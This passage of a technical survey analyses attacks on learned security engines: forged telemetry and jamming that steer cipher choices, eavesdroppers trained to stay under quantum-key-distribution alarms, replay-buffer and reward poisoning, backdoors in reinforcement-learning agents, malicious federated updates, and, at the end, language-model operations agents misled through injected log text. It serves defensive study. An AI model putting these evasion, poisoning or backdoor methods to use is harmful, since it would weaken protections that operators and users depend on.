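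$$\hat{s} \in B(s), \qquad a = \pi(\hat{s}), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the next state and $P$ is the rule for how one state follows another. Suppose a vehicle's radio channel loses 2% of its packets, but a forged report gives the loss as 30%. The engine picks a setting suited to 30% loss, and the vehicle then has to use it on a channel that loses 2%.

Most of the assumptions are in the definition of $B(s)$. Researchers who attack game-playing agents often allow a small change to every input, such as a slight shift in the brightness of each pixel. For a security engine, $B(s)$ should depend on who can write to which input. For CAAP, it would include changes to the packet error rate but not to the vehicle's own speed, and a forger need not keep the changes small. An engine that withstands a 1% change in all its inputs could still fail against a large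 change in one of them.

A trained engine responds to readings in a fixed way, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Choosing false readings over time then becomes a Markov decision process, which the attacker can solve with reinforcement learning. The attacker can also plan ahead, for example by accepting an hour of harmless settings to deplete a stock of keys that the engine will need later.

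In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker tries to make the engine's total reward as low as possible. That goal doesn't always suit an attack on a security engine. AHAF's reward subtracts penalties for delay and cost, so an attacker who pushes AHAF from a post-quantum protocol to a fast classical one might leave the reward unchanged or even raise it. A test that tracks only the reward would miss this attack, so the tester also has to record which settings the engine chose.

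### False readings and real disturbances

The model describes an attacker who falsifies measurements. An attacker can also jam a channel, drop packets or flood a processor with requests. These attacks change the system's true state, so signed telemetry doesn't stop them.

A plausibility check that compares several instruments could catch a forged packet error rate if it clashes with a normal signal-to-noise ratio and normal delays. The check may miss a jammer, which disturbs all three measurements together, as bad weather would.

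Real disturbances are harder and riskier for the attacker to create. A jammer must keep a transmitter running within range for as long as the effect is meant to last, and investigators can look for the signal. Jamming also harms the connection directly, whatever the engine does. To measure how much harm the engine adds, a tester would have to compare it with a fixed configuration on the same jammed channel.

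Sengupta and colleagues include both kinds of attack in their threat model, though not quite consistently. In their text, the attacker can forge the signal-to-noise ratio, but their table of assumptions lists that ratio among sensor readings that are noisy but not forged, and there the attacker can degrade the channel instead. If the table is right, authenticating that sensor would not help CAAP, because the attacker changes the reading only by disturbing the real channel.

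Noetzold and colleagues filter their telemetry before it enters the engine's state, because ordinary network jitter can look like an attack. The filter removes outliers within a sliding window. This suits brief spikes, but if a disturbance builds up slowly or outlasts the window, the disturbed readings become the baseline for identifying outliers. The state also contains running averages of delay and failure rates, plus a trust score for each device, so bad readings can go on affecting the engine's choices after the attacker has stopped. Their adversarial tests covered coordinated negotiation failures, sudden latency spikes and abrupt rule changes, and they acknowledge that they only partly explored manipulated telemetry.

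### Decision margins

Bad readings change the engine's choice only if they move the options relative to each other. Take an engine that picks the option with the lowest cost. The best option $a$ costs $L(a)$ and the next best, $b$, costs $L(b)$, so the decision margin is $m = L(b) - L(a)$. If an attack adds $e_a$ to the first cost and $e_b$ to the second, the engine switches to $b$ when

$$e_a - e_b > m.$$

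Raising the costs of both options equally does not change the engine's choice, however large the rise, but a small unequal change can reverse it when the margin is thin. The size of the margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far an attacker can move the difference between the two costs. For a hand-written formula, calculating this is often simple arithmetic. A neural network's output can change steeply between neighbouring states, so researchers compute certificates for trained policies that bound this change.

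Margins also shrink to zero where the engine switches from one option to another. If the scores vary smoothly, the two options must score equally at some point along the way, and near that point a tiny change in what the engine observes decides the outcome. That change can weaken security even when the two scores are nearly equal, because each score combines security with speed. A slow post-quantum protocol and a fast classical one can have the same total score, but an attacker who records traffic to decrypt later would gain much more from the classical one.

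### CAAP's context-manipulation test

CAAP is one of the few cryptographic engines whose designers published a test of this kind. Sengupta and colleagues applied bounded changes to the signal-to-noise ratio and the processor load and recalculated the cost of each option. Every option's cost rose, but the ranking of the options stayed the same. They conclude that bounded manipulation does not make the engine choose erratically or let an attacker control its choices.

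| Option | Normal cost | Cost under attack | Increase | Share of selections | Extra run time on the slower processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 26.9% | 0.83 ms |
| Dilithium | 1.29 | 1.55 | 0.26 | 4.0% | 1.25 ms |
| Classic McEliece | 1.59 | 1.85 | 0.26 | under 1% | 0.42 ms |
| SPHINCS+ | 1.89 | 2.15 | 0.26 | 69.1% | 3.75 ms |

All four costs rise by exactly 0.26. (The increases and the extra run times were calculated for this report by subtracting published figures.) Adding the same number to every cost can't change their order, however large the number is. The test therefore covers an attacker who raises every cost by the same amount, and such an attacker can't influence the choice.

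The paper's hardware measurements suggest that a real disturbance would not affect the four schemes so evenly. Sengupta and colleagues ran them on a 1.2 GHz processor and on an 800 MHz one, and each took about one and a half times as long on the slower chip. Since the schemes start from different run times, the same proportional slowdown adds nine times as much delay to SPHINCS+ as to McEliece. An attacker who keeps the processor busy should have a similar effect, which would improve McEliece's position relative to the other three. A bad radio channel should also affect the schemes unevenly, because a 17-kilobyte signature takes longer to send, and to resend after losses, than a one-kilobyte ciphertext.

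The context also affects the score through the weights on latency, computation, communication and security, which CAAP adjusts according to the conditions it predicts. Each weight multiplies a different number for each of the four options, so changing it almost always moves their scores by different amounts. The paper doesn't explain how disturbing two inputs added the same constant to every cost. The test may have added a shared penalty directly instead of passing the disturbed readings through the full scoring process.

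The selection shares also show that the engine usually chose SPHINCS+, the option with the highest total cost. The published ranking evidently doesn't predict what the engine selects, so the ranking's survival under attack is little evidence that the selections would survive. The algorithm's last step, as described, may explain part of this mismatch. It returns a Pareto-optimal candidate, meaning one that no other candidate beats on every objective at once. Several candidates can meet that condition, including some with a high total cost.

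A more informative test would feed disturbed readings to the running engine and measure how often it selects each option with and without the attack. It would also let the attacker search, within a stated limit, for the disturbance that favours a particular option. Sengupta and colleagues report neither the size of their disturbance nor how often the engine selects each option under attack.

### The stability theorem

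The paper also offers a proof that small errors in the readings leave CAAP's choice unchanged. It rests on a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a quantity can change. If the context shifts by a distance $\varepsilon$, the cost of any option shifts by at most $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is a constant. Sengupta and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for the error in the predicted context, which gives

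$$|\hat{L}(a) - L(a)| \le K\varepsilon$$

for every option $a$, where $L(a)$ is its cost in the true context and $\hat{L}(a)$ its cost in the predicted one. They write $\Delta_{\min}$ for the smallest gap between the costs of any two options. The theorem states that the engine makes the same choice in both contexts whenever

$$K\varepsilon < \Delta_{\min}.$$

This condition is too weak, because two costs can move in opposite directions. Let $a$ be the best option in the true context and $b$ any other. At worst, the error raises the cost of $a$ by $K\varepsilon$ and lowers the cost of $b$ by the same amount, so

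$$\hat{L}(b) - \hat{L}(a) \ge L(b) - L(a) - 2K\varepsilon \ge \Delta_{\min} - 2K\varepsilon.$$

The order is safe only if the right-hand side is positive, which requires $2K\varepsilon < \Delta_{\min}$. The published costs provide an example. Kyber costs 1.09 and Dilithium 1.29, so the smallest gap is 0.20. With $K\varepsilon = 0.15$, the published condition holds. But an error of 0.15 in each direction turns the costs into 1.24 and 1.14, and Dilithium wins. (Both the corrected condition and the example are the present author's own check of the proof and do not appear in the paper.)

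The mistake is easy to fix, and the corrected theorem guarantees stability for errors half as large. In their experiments, Sengupta and colleagues found that the selection was stable for prediction errors up to 0.10, and that the engine switched more often as the error grew beyond that. If $K$ were 1, the corrected limit would also be 0.10, half the gap of 0.20, but the paper gives no value for $K$, so the match may be a coincidence. The errors in that experiment were noise, which rarely pushes two particular costs apart in the most damaging way, but an attacker would do so deliberately.

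Other limits remain after the repair. The theorem assumes that the gap between options is never zero, which fails at the boundaries where an adaptive engine changes its choice. It also assumes that the engine always takes the option with the lowest cost, and the selection shares cast doubt on that. Finally, it does not address jamming. Its $\varepsilon$ measures the distance between the predicted context and the true one, which is zero if the engine correctly predicts a jammed channel. The theorem then guarantees that the engine will choose the option that suits the jammed channel, which may be the choice the attacker wanted.

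### Steering towards heavier settings

The best evidence that an attacker could benefit from heavier settings comes from the ESP32-S3, the smallest device Noetzold and colleagues tested, with 512 kilobytes of working memory. When the engine chose demanding parameters such as Kyber-1024 while the processor was at peak load, a watchdog timer occasionally restarted the device. This timer resets a device when its program fails to respond in time.

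Noetzold and colleagues report the restarts as an implementation problem. No attacker provoked them, and the paper doesn't say how often they happened, but an outsider could try to create the same conditions. The engine is meant to reserve its most demanding options for risky traffic, and in the recorded data the risk score correlated at more than 0.8 with both resource use and delay. A burst of suspicious-looking requests could raise the risk score while keeping the processor busy, so the engine would choose those options when the device is least able to run them. Each restart would interrupt whatever the device was doing.

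The proposed remedy is a check that rejects any choice needing more memory than the device has free. This should prevent many of the restarts, but it doesn't measure processor load, and load can rise after the check has passed. A rejected choice also triggers the fallback, so an attacker who pushed the engine towards choices that need more memory could end up forcing the plain AES setting. Whether the fallback weakens the connection depends on how the two sides obtained the AES key, which isn't part of that setting.

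Heavier settings reduce performance even when nothing crashes. On the same microcontroller, measured throughput was 20 megabits per second with AES-256 and 5 with Kyber-512. Noetzold and colleagues also warn that frequent re-keying may wear out a small device's memory sooner, and that the long-term effect of post-quantum algorithms on battery life is still an open problem. A patient attacker could exploit both by keeping the engine on high alert for months.

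According to Sengupta and colleagues, CAAP falls back on SPHINCS+, the slowest of its four schemes, when conditions are unstable, and on McEliece when noise is extreme. A jammer can cause either condition. The experiments also included a version that used reinforcement learning alone, which overreacted to a weak signal by frequently choosing McEliece-based schemes. A jammer could make a vehicle using such an engine send a 240-kilobyte public key over the jammed channel. The full version of CAAP spread its choices more evenly, but the experiments did not include an attacker. A third version used NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, and settled almost entirely on one configuration. Observation attacks can do little against an engine that hardly responds to its observations, but such an engine also offers little advantage over a fixed setting.

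Another theorem in the paper bounds latency, but too loosely to rule out upward steering. Under this bound, the chosen option's latency is at most that of the slowest option, plus a small term for changes in speed and signal. Every option on the list meets the bound, so the engine could choose SPHINCS+ without violating the theorem, even under a 15-millisecond budget that SPHINCS+ exceeds when used alone.

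### Eavesdroppers who stay below an alarm

Some engines also rely on physical detection of eavesdropping. AHAF includes the error rate of a quantum link in its state, and the designs by Noetzold and colleagues and by Bishwas and colleagues can both use quantum key distribution. In 2026, two groups simulated eavesdroppers who adapt their behaviour to avoid this detection. Neither simulation included a decision engine, so the effect on engines can only be inferred.

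BB84, the oldest protocol for quantum key distribution, detects eavesdropping by the errors it causes. The sender encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, using one of two bases (orientations) picked at random. The receiver also measures in a random basis, and the two keep only the bits for which their bases matched. An eavesdropper who intercepts a photon has to guess the basis. A wrong guess disturbs the photon, and intercepting every photon makes about 25% of the kept bits disagree. The two parties announce their error rate and abandon the session if it exceeds about 11%. Ordinary channel noise causes the same kind of error, so the threshold has to allow for it, and an eavesdropper can try to keep the errors from interception within that allowance.

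*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) used tabular Q-learning to train such an eavesdropper. Each simulated session had 1,000 photons in ten blocks of 100, with an error rate announced after every block. The eavesdropper chose whether to intercept each photon based on the last announced error rate, the number of interceptions so far in the block, and the block's position in the session. It gained one point for a correct basis, lost one for a wrong basis, gained two for each block it survived, and lost 50 when the alarm went off. Bagunu compared it with an attacker that intercepted at a constant rate, giving an expected error rate of 10.5%, just under the threshold.

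| Channel noise | Learned attacker: sessions detected | Learned attacker: bits gained | Constant-rate attacker: sessions detected | Constant-rate attacker: bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28% | 10.5 | 99.4% | 46.6 |
| 3% | 29.8% | 19.1 | 99.6% | 40.8 |
| 5% | 91.7% | 32.1 | 98.8% | 29.0 |

At 1% noise, the alarm caught the learned attacker 355 times less often than the constant-rate one. At 5% noise, the advantage almost disappeared.

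The headline ratio overstates what learning contributed. At 1% noise, the constant-rate attacker intercepts 38% of the photons. The learned attacker gained 10.5 bits at one bit for every two interceptions, so it must have intercepted only about 21 photons in 1,000. Bagunu didn't test a constant rate that low. A rough calculation for this report suggests that an attacker who intercepts 2.1% of photons at random would raise the error rate from 1% to about 1.5%, gain the same 10.5 bits and trigger the alarm in roughly 0.2% of sessions. If so, the learned attacker was rarely detected because it intercepted very few photons, which requires no learning.

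The simulated alarm is also crude. A block of 100 photons leaves about 50 bits to compare, so six errors are usually enough to end the session. By a similar illustrative calculation, a channel with 5% noise and no eavesdropper would set off the alarm in about a third of sessions. Larger blocks would reduce false alarms, but they would also help an attacker who aims for an error rate of 10.5%, because the measured rate would then seldom exceed 11%.

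All three learning algorithms that Bagunu tried did learn one trick, which was to intercept more photons in the last block of a session, when being caught could no longer reduce their future gains. At 3% noise, Q-learning went from 3.3 interceptions per block to 4.4, and a variant called double Q-learning went from 4.5 to 11.2. The increase disappeared when the number of blocks varied randomly between 5 and 15, but detection rates hardly changed. Attackers could use similar timing against security engines that reassess the threat on a fixed schedule, and randomizing the schedule would remove only that part of the problem.

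The second simulation gives better evidence that adapting helps. Mordarski, Gras and colleagues (2026), in *Learnt Attacks on Quantum Key Distribution under Channel Noise and Device Drift*, studied channels whose noise drifts between equipment calibrations. One of their test cases was E91, a protocol in which two parties share pairs of entangled particles. The parties monitor a statistic that both noise and eavesdropping lower, and abort if its average over 50 rounds falls below a threshold. In each round, the attacker picked one of 26 prepared attacks or left the particles alone.

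An attacker who repeats one attack throughout has to choose one that goes undetected in the noisiest stretch of the channel, while an adaptive attacker can hold back during that stretch and take more when the channel is quiet. The best single attack that never triggered the alarm gave the eavesdropper at most 0.135 bits of information per key bit. A trained agent that adapted its attacks reached 0.348 with no detections. A simple rule, which always chose the most informative attack that kept the recent average above the threshold, did slightly better at 0.351. Here too the benefit came from responding to conditions, which required only a few lines of ordinary code. The simulation favored the attacker by assuming that she knows the current noise level exactly, and it left out the random fluctuations of a finite sample.

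Neither result breaks quantum key distribution. As Mordarski and colleagues explain, the standard security proofs assume the eavesdropper caused all the observed disturbance, whatever its real source, and use it to bound what she could know. The two parties then shorten their key enough to make that knowledge useless. Such proofs can also cover attackers who adapt from round to round. The leak matters when operators rely on measurements of their equipment to treat part of the noise as harmless and set their safety margin accordingly.

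A decision engine can make the same mistake. If it takes the absence of an alarm to mean that no one is eavesdropping, it may lower the threat level and relax other settings while someone listens just under the threshold. The engine would do better to use the measured error rate itself and assume, as in the proofs, that an attacker caused all of it.

An attacker can also benefit from triggering the alarm. In Bagunu's simulation, an eavesdropper who intercepted every photon ended every session in the first block. The engine must then protect the traffic another way, and Noetzold and colleagues say their system reverts to its fallback when quantum key material runs short. Someone with access to the optical fibre can therefore either avoid or trigger the alarm, and could use either to influence the setting. A hybrid that combines quantum and post-quantum keys limits the damage if the engine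 keeps the post-quantum half when the quantum half fails.

An attacker can also hide more when an alarm relies on averaged measurements. BB84 produces a separate error rate for each of its two bases, and Mordarski and colleagues compared a limit on the average of the two with a limit of the same size on each. For a channel with all its noise in one basis, the separate limits cut the eavesdropper's best chance of guessing a bit from 78.6% to 76.3%, without requiring new measurements. Averaging over time carries a similar risk for engines like the one Pokharel and colleagues describe, which combines several rounds to set its threat level. An attacker who knows how many rounds the engine combines could follow each suspicious round with enough quiet ones to keep the threat level down.

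## Attacks on what the engine learns

When a jammer switches off, an engine that has finished training returns to its old choices as soon as the readings recover. An engine that is still training may not, because it has stored data from the jamming and keeps learning from it. Poisoning means manipulating the data, rewards or model updates that an engine learns from.

Outsiders can influence the training data of Noetzold and colleagues' engine. After each transaction, the engine stores the state, action, reward and next state $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer. Training later adjusts the policy using batches of 64 records from this buffer. Anyone who can delay or drop packets can change the recorded delays and failures, which in turn affect the reward.

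The buffer held 10,000 records, and the experiments processed just over 30,000 requests in 72 hours. As an illustration, if a deployed engine had a buffer of the same size and handled requests at that rate, new records would replace the whole buffer in about a day. Noetzold and colleagues also propose retraining the engine whenever its average reward falls below a threshold, since a fall suggests that conditions have changed. An attacker who causes failures lowers that average and can therefore trigger retraining on the records those failures produced.

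Engines that stop learning before deployment are less exposed to attacks on what they learn. Network-defence agents, for example, usually train in a simulator, so an attacker has to reach the simulator, its data or the finished model.

### Where the manipulation enters

| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned states | Readings in the training records, such as a compromised machine marked as clean | Control of some sensors or alerts, or access to the records |
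| Poisoned rewards | The score recorded for an action | Access to the records, the reward calculation or its inputs |
| Environment poisoning | What really happens after an action | The ability to disturb the network |
| Malicious federated updates | The model parameters that one site sends to be averaged with others | Control of a participating site |
| Backdoors | Records that tie a chosen trigger to a chosen action | Access to the records, and a way to produce the trigger later |

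The categories overlap, since a backdoor attack alters states, actions and rewards together, and a malicious site can plant a backdoor through its update. Environment poisoning is the easiest attack for an outsider because it requires no access to the engine or its data. Checks for false records also can't detect it, because every record is true.

### Two false readings per step

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment on poisoning a learned network defender. The researchers, from the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, emulated a network of 32 machines and 48 links. In software-defined networking, a central program, the controller, configures the switches, so an agent can cut off a machine by sending the controller one instruction. An intruder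 already controlled three machines and was moving towards a critical server, compromising every machine on the way.

The agent received 80 bits as input, one for each machine (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). It had 68 possible actions, each of which isolated and patched a machine, reconnected a machine, moved the critical server, or did nothing. Han and colleagues trained two types of agent. A double deep Q-network (DDQN) uses one neural network to pick the best next action and another to estimate that action's value, which reduces overestimation of the value. A3C runs several copies of the learner in parallel and learns a policy directly. A machine counted as preserved if it stayed uncompromised and could still reach the critical server. Without poisoning, the DDQN agent preserved 21 machines and the A3C agent preserved 20.

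The first attack flipped the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, selecting those that would most increase the DDQN agent's training error. Training took longer, but the agent still learned the optimal actions, perhaps because the flips did not target one particular action. If flips affected 5% of the rewards for every action equally, each action's average reward would shrink to 90% of its true value, and the best action would remain the best. This calculation is only rough, because the attack did not spread its flips evenly.

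False states did far more damage. At each step, the attacker could report one clean machine as compromised and one compromised machine as clean. Against the DDQN agent, the attacker searched for the false readings $\delta$ that gave the lowest value to $a'$, the action the agent currently considered best in the new state:

$$\min_{\delta}\; Q(s' + \delta,\, a').$$

The average number of preserved machines fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent.

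This attacker knew the model and could falsify the status of any machine. Han and colleagues then limited the attacker to false alarms on two particular machines and missed compromises on two others. This weakened the attack, but the agents still preserved fewer than half as many machines as they did without an attack. Attackers without access to the model trained their own agents and used them to choose the false readings, with only slightly less success. Poisoning just the first three steps of each episode also worked, though less well.

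As a countermeasure, Han and colleagues raised every positive reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, unless the agent had picked the action at random. They reasoned that early in an attack the agent's choices are probably still good, so a small bonus could offset the attacker's pressure against them. This made the DDQN agent much less vulnerable to the attack with restricted machines. They did not test the countermeasure against an attacker who knew about the bonus.

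### An attacker who sees half the network

The bonus worked poorly when most of the same group moved to a larger network. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) emulated a network of 100 machines and 172 links. The attacker could see only 34 machines and 46 links in the first set-up, and 51 machines and 80 links in the second. The researchers trained a substitute agent on the visible part and used it to choose false readings for the real agents. Without poisoning, the best policy preserved 92 machines in the first set-up and 82 in the second.

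In the most damaging version, the attacker saw 51 machines, could raise false alarms on eight and hide compromises on two, and inserted up to two false readings of each type per step. The intruder then captured the critical server in almost every run.

Random errors were much less harmful. The simulated detector normally missed one compromised machine in ten, and Han and colleagues found that missing as many as one in four made no obvious difference to the results. A detector's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do by choosing which errors the detector makes.

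More false readings per step did not always help the attacker. When the attacker could raise false alarms on six machines, one false reading of each type per step did more harm than two of each. Han and colleagues think the slower attack poisoned more steps before it ran out of machines whose readings it could falsify.

Their new defence, called inversion, tries to undo the attacker's calculation. It takes the reported state $s' + \delta$, finds the action $b$ that looks best there, and searches for the correction $\delta'$ that makes this action look as good as possible:

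$$\max_{\delta'}\; Q(s' + \delta + \delta',\, b).$$

The defender doesn't know which machines' readings the attacker can falsify, so the search covers all machines. The defender also has to guess how many readings are false. Han and colleagues tried guesses of one, two and three of each type when the true number was two. On average, inversion reduced the intruder's capture of the critical server from almost 100% of runs to under 30%. When there was no attack, the agent usually still learned the best policy, and the affected DDQN agents lost only one extra machine.

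Inversion slows training considerably, and it relies on the values of the same model that the attacker is corrupting. If the false readings have already changed which action looks best, the search will favour the wrong action. Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who planned around the defence. In both studies they also assumed that the attacker could write false readings into the agent's view, so the results show the effect of a few false readings but not how hard they are to insert.

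### Backdoors that keep rewards in range

An agent that loses most of its machines will probably fail its acceptance test, but a backdoored agent can pass because it behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. It then takes an action the attacker chose in advance.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, explain why earlier backdoor attacks were easy to block. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while the attacker's target action ends the episode with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the good action is worth

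$$\frac{0.95}{1 - 0.95} = 19.$$

If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can raise the target action's reward by at most 1, which is far too little for the attack to work. Earlier attackers therefore wrote very large false rewards into the data. A check for rewards outside the normal range catches these, and many training programs clip them anyway.

Rathbun and colleagues' attack changes the recorded action instead. The attacker finds steps where the agent's action turned out well, inserts the trigger into the recorded state, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action, taken when the trigger was present, led to a good outcome. In the example, the target action is now worth 19 plus the permitted bonus of 1, so it is worth more than the good action, and every reward is within range.

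Rathbun and colleagues tested their attack on seven tasks, including CAGE Challenge 2, a network-defence scenario where the target action was to do nothing. After the attack poisoned 1% of the training steps, the agent did nothing in 93% of the states that contained the trigger. With 0.5% poisoned, it did nothing in 31% of them. The standard deviation was about 15 percentage points in both cases. Under the same limit on rewards, two earlier attacks had success rates below 6%. Without the replacement of actions, the new attack's success rate was also at or below about 5%.

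The attack requires write access to the stored training records, which in practice comes through an insider, a compromised training server or a tampered software library. Someone with that access might have simpler ways to do harm, but a backdoor could stay in the finished model after the defender closes the original breach. For an engine that selects encryption, the trigger could be an unusual combination of payload size and timing, which an outsider could produce at will. Nobody appears to have tested this on a cryptographic engine.

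An attacker can also manipulate rewards more carefully than by flipping 5% of them. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers a learned controller for a wireless network with a reconfigurable surface, a panel that adjusts how it reflects radio signals. The attacker waits until the controller's recent rewards are high, then reverses their sign or multiplies them by a factor below 1, so that good actions look bad. This attacker knows the decision problem and the learning algorithm, and the controller manages radio performance rather than security settings. But the attack doesn't need rewards outside the normal range, and it affects good and bad actions unequally. The flips in the 2018 experiment affected both equally, which may have protected the agent.

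### One failed handshake in twenty-four

An attacker can achieve a similar effect on an encryption engine without access to its records. In Noetzold and colleagues' design, the reward for each transaction is

$$r = w_{sec}S - w_{lat}L - w_{cost}C - w_{comp}V - w_{fail}F.$$

$S$ is the quality of the security outcome, between 0 and 1. $L$ is latency, $C$ is computing and energy cost, $V$ measures violations of the security rules, and $F$ marks a failure. The example below uses weights of 1 for security, 0.5 for latency, 0.25 for cost and 2 for failure, all within the paper's ranges. It assumes no violations, and the values for the two options are invented.

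| Outcome | Security | Latency | Cost | Failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong option succeeds | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Weak option succeeds | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Strong option fails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | −2.35 |
| Weak option fails | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −2.075 |

If nothing fails, the engine learns to choose the strong option, by a margin of 0.125. Now suppose an attacker on the network path disrupts a share $p$ of the strong handshakes and leaves the weak ones alone. The larger messages of post-quantum algorithms would help the attacker tell them apart. The two options have the same average reward when

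$$0.65(1-p) - 2.35p = 0.525,$$

which gives $p = 0.125/3$, or about 4.2%. Once the attacker disrupts more than one strong handshake in 24, the weak option earns more on average, and an engine that learns from these records will come to prefer it.

The threshold depends on the weights. Raising the failure weight to 5, the top of its range, lowers the threshold to 2.1%. A heavy penalty for failure is meant to make the engine reliable, but it also makes each disrupted handshake count for more. Raising the security weight to 2 instead increases the threshold to 13%.

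For deployments with strict rules, Noetzold and colleagues also describe limits on long-run averages, such as how often the fallback takes over. The training method enforces these limits with adaptive multipliers, which increase the effective penalty while the engine exceeds a limit. An attacker who causes enough failures could therefore make training penalise failure more heavily.

The example leaves out several things that would make the attack harder. It compares single decisions, but the engine also takes later rewards into account. It applies only where the security rules permit both options, and DN25 rules can require post-quantum or hybrid protection for critical control traffic. The engine also learns different choices for different situations, so failures on one route won't necessarily change its behaviour on another.

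What the engine learns also depends on when the attacker interferes. In the published pseudocode, when negotiation fails, the engine logs the outcome under the fallback that replaced its original choice, so the penalty would count against the fallback rather than the strong option. An attacker who wants the engine to avoid the strong option would do better to let negotiation succeed and then break the handshake.

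Once the preference has flipped, the effect can outlast the attack, because the engine rarely tries the strong option and so collects few new records that could correct the mistake. During training, its rate of random choices fell to 1%. If the engine kept that rate in service and spread its random choices evenly among all twenty options, it would randomly try any given option about once in 2,000 decisions.

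### Ordinary failures as cover

In Noetzold and colleagues' experiments, the overall failure rate was about one in five, with 17.5% for classical algorithms, 19.5% for post-quantum ones, 20% for hybrids and 22% for quantum key distribution. Each of these rates is more than four times the 4.2% in the example. That alone doesn't show that the engine's preference would have flipped, because weak options fail too, and the difference between the options' failure rates matters more than the overall rate.

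Ordinary failures reduce the margin because a failed strong handshake loses more reward than a failed weak one. If both options in the example already fail 17.5% of the time, the strong one earns 0.125 on average and the weak one 0.07. The attacker then needs to add only about 1.8 percentage points of failures to the strong option. With the measured failure rates for post-quantum and classical algorithms, the weak option earns slightly more (0.070 to 0.065) even without an attacker. The real engine chose post-quantum algorithms more often than any other family, so its margins must differ from those in this invented example.

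Noetzold and colleagues mention "outlier and poisoning detectors" that remove anomalous or inconsistent feedback before it enters the replay buffer, but they don't specify how these detectors work, what thresholds they use or how well they performed. A filter that examines records one at a time would have little evidence of the attack, because a disrupted handshake looks the same as an ordinary timeout and receives the same reward, −2.35, as any other failed strong handshake.

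A monitor that tracks the failure rate of each algorithm family would have a better chance of detecting the attack. By a rough calculation, distinguishing a failure rate of 21.3% from the usual 19.5% takes about 1,900 post-quantum handshakes, or around 14 hours at the pace of the experiments. Replacing the buffer would take a day, so the defender could notice the attack before it had affected all of the stored data. This assumes that the normal rate is stable, but a new batch of devices or a firmware update could easily shift it by two points. A patient attacker could also raise the failure rate slowly, as in a "boiling frog" attack on an anomaly detector that Han and colleagues list in their 2018 survey.

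Human operators are unlikely to do better. If each failure triggered a notification, they would receive more than 80 notifications an hour at the reported rates, and the attack in the example would add two or three.

If a monitor detects the change, the operator could discard the failed handshakes to protect the engine from the attack. But then the engine wouldn't learn that some devices really can't handle an algorithm, and it would keep choosing settings that don't work.

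### Averaging models across sites

Noetzold and colleagues use federated learning, averaging the policies that several sites have trained. They argue that this stops the shared policy from adapting too closely to temporary anomalies or inconsistent telemetry at one site. Their argument is reasonable when the anomaly is local and the sites are honest. If an attacker disrupts handshakes at one of ten equally weighted sites, that site's changes count for only a tenth of the average. But if the sites share a network provider or a central gateway, the attacker may be able to poison many of them at once, and averaging then offers little protection.

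A malicious site can get around the dilution by exaggerating its update. Suppose $K$ sites have equal weight and all the honest ones send roughly the same parameters $\theta$. A malicious site that wants the result to be $\theta^*$ can send

$$\theta + K(\theta^* - \theta).$$

The average is then $\theta^*$, and the server distributes it to every site. (This calculation is simplified, and Noetzold and colleagues did not test this attack.) An update that large is easy to spot if someone checks its size, and robust aggregation methods limit how much any one site can contribute. The paper's example of how to combine the models is weighted averaging, and it describes no such limit.

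Digital signatures keep outsiders from forging an update, but a malicious participant can sign its own. In Pokharel and colleagues' system, the engine's choices can also affect the safety of other models. If an attacker tricks the engine into treating the network as quiet, most updates to the shared model go unsigned, which may make it easier to forge one and poison that model.

### Random failures and chosen ones

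Noetzold and colleagues trained and tested their engine under adverse conditions. They ran 10,000 automated handshakes with delay variations of 1 to 50 milliseconds and packet loss of 0.1% to 5%, then used the measurements to calibrate a training simulator. The simulator drew successes and failures at random from the fitted distributions and added adversarial scenarios. Training began with harmless traffic and gradually introduced more complex attacks.

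They conclude that the engine is resilient under these conditions but do not report success rates or algorithm choices separately for the adversarial scenarios. They also report no test in which an attacker searched for the failures that would change the policy most. The experiments therefore do not show whether an attacker could teach the engine to prefer weaker settings.

Results on network defenders suggest that a test can miss serious weaknesses when its attacker follows a fixed script. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to plan attacks on defence agents that had already finished training. A second model turned each plan into a program that ran against the defender in a simulator, and the outcome served as the planner's reward. The trained attacker worsened the scores of four defenders in the CAGE 4 environment by an average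 of 628% compared with the simulators' standard scripted attackers. In another environment, CyberWheel, it eliminated more than 99% of the defender's reward. It also learned to avoid decoy machines, unlike the scripted attackers.

The approach Masukawa and colleagues used would also work for testing an engine that keeps learning, although they did not poison any training data and their defenders protect networks rather than choose ciphers. A program could choose which handshakes to disrupt, within a fixed budget, and earn a reward each time the retrained engine picked a weaker setting than it would have before.

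## Engines built on language models

The engines described so far take in numbers, or categories that a program can turn into numbers. An engine built on a large language model also takes in text, so an attacker can send it a false explanation of a problem and a harmful repair. Such an engine can usually do more than pick actions from a fixed list, because the model writes commands and the surrounding software runs them.

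### From a log entry to a changed setting

Companies use language-model agents to manage web services and cloud servers, a practice the industry calls AIOps (AI for IT operations). In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first security analysis of these agents. They also describe a working cycle that fits most of the agents, despite differences in design.

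1. An alert, a support ticket or a chat message activates the agent.
2. The model writes a request for information, such as the latest log entries of a web server. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model has already received. This repeats for several rounds.
3. The agent names a cause and proposes a remedy.
4. A person carries out the remedy, or another agent does so through a command line.

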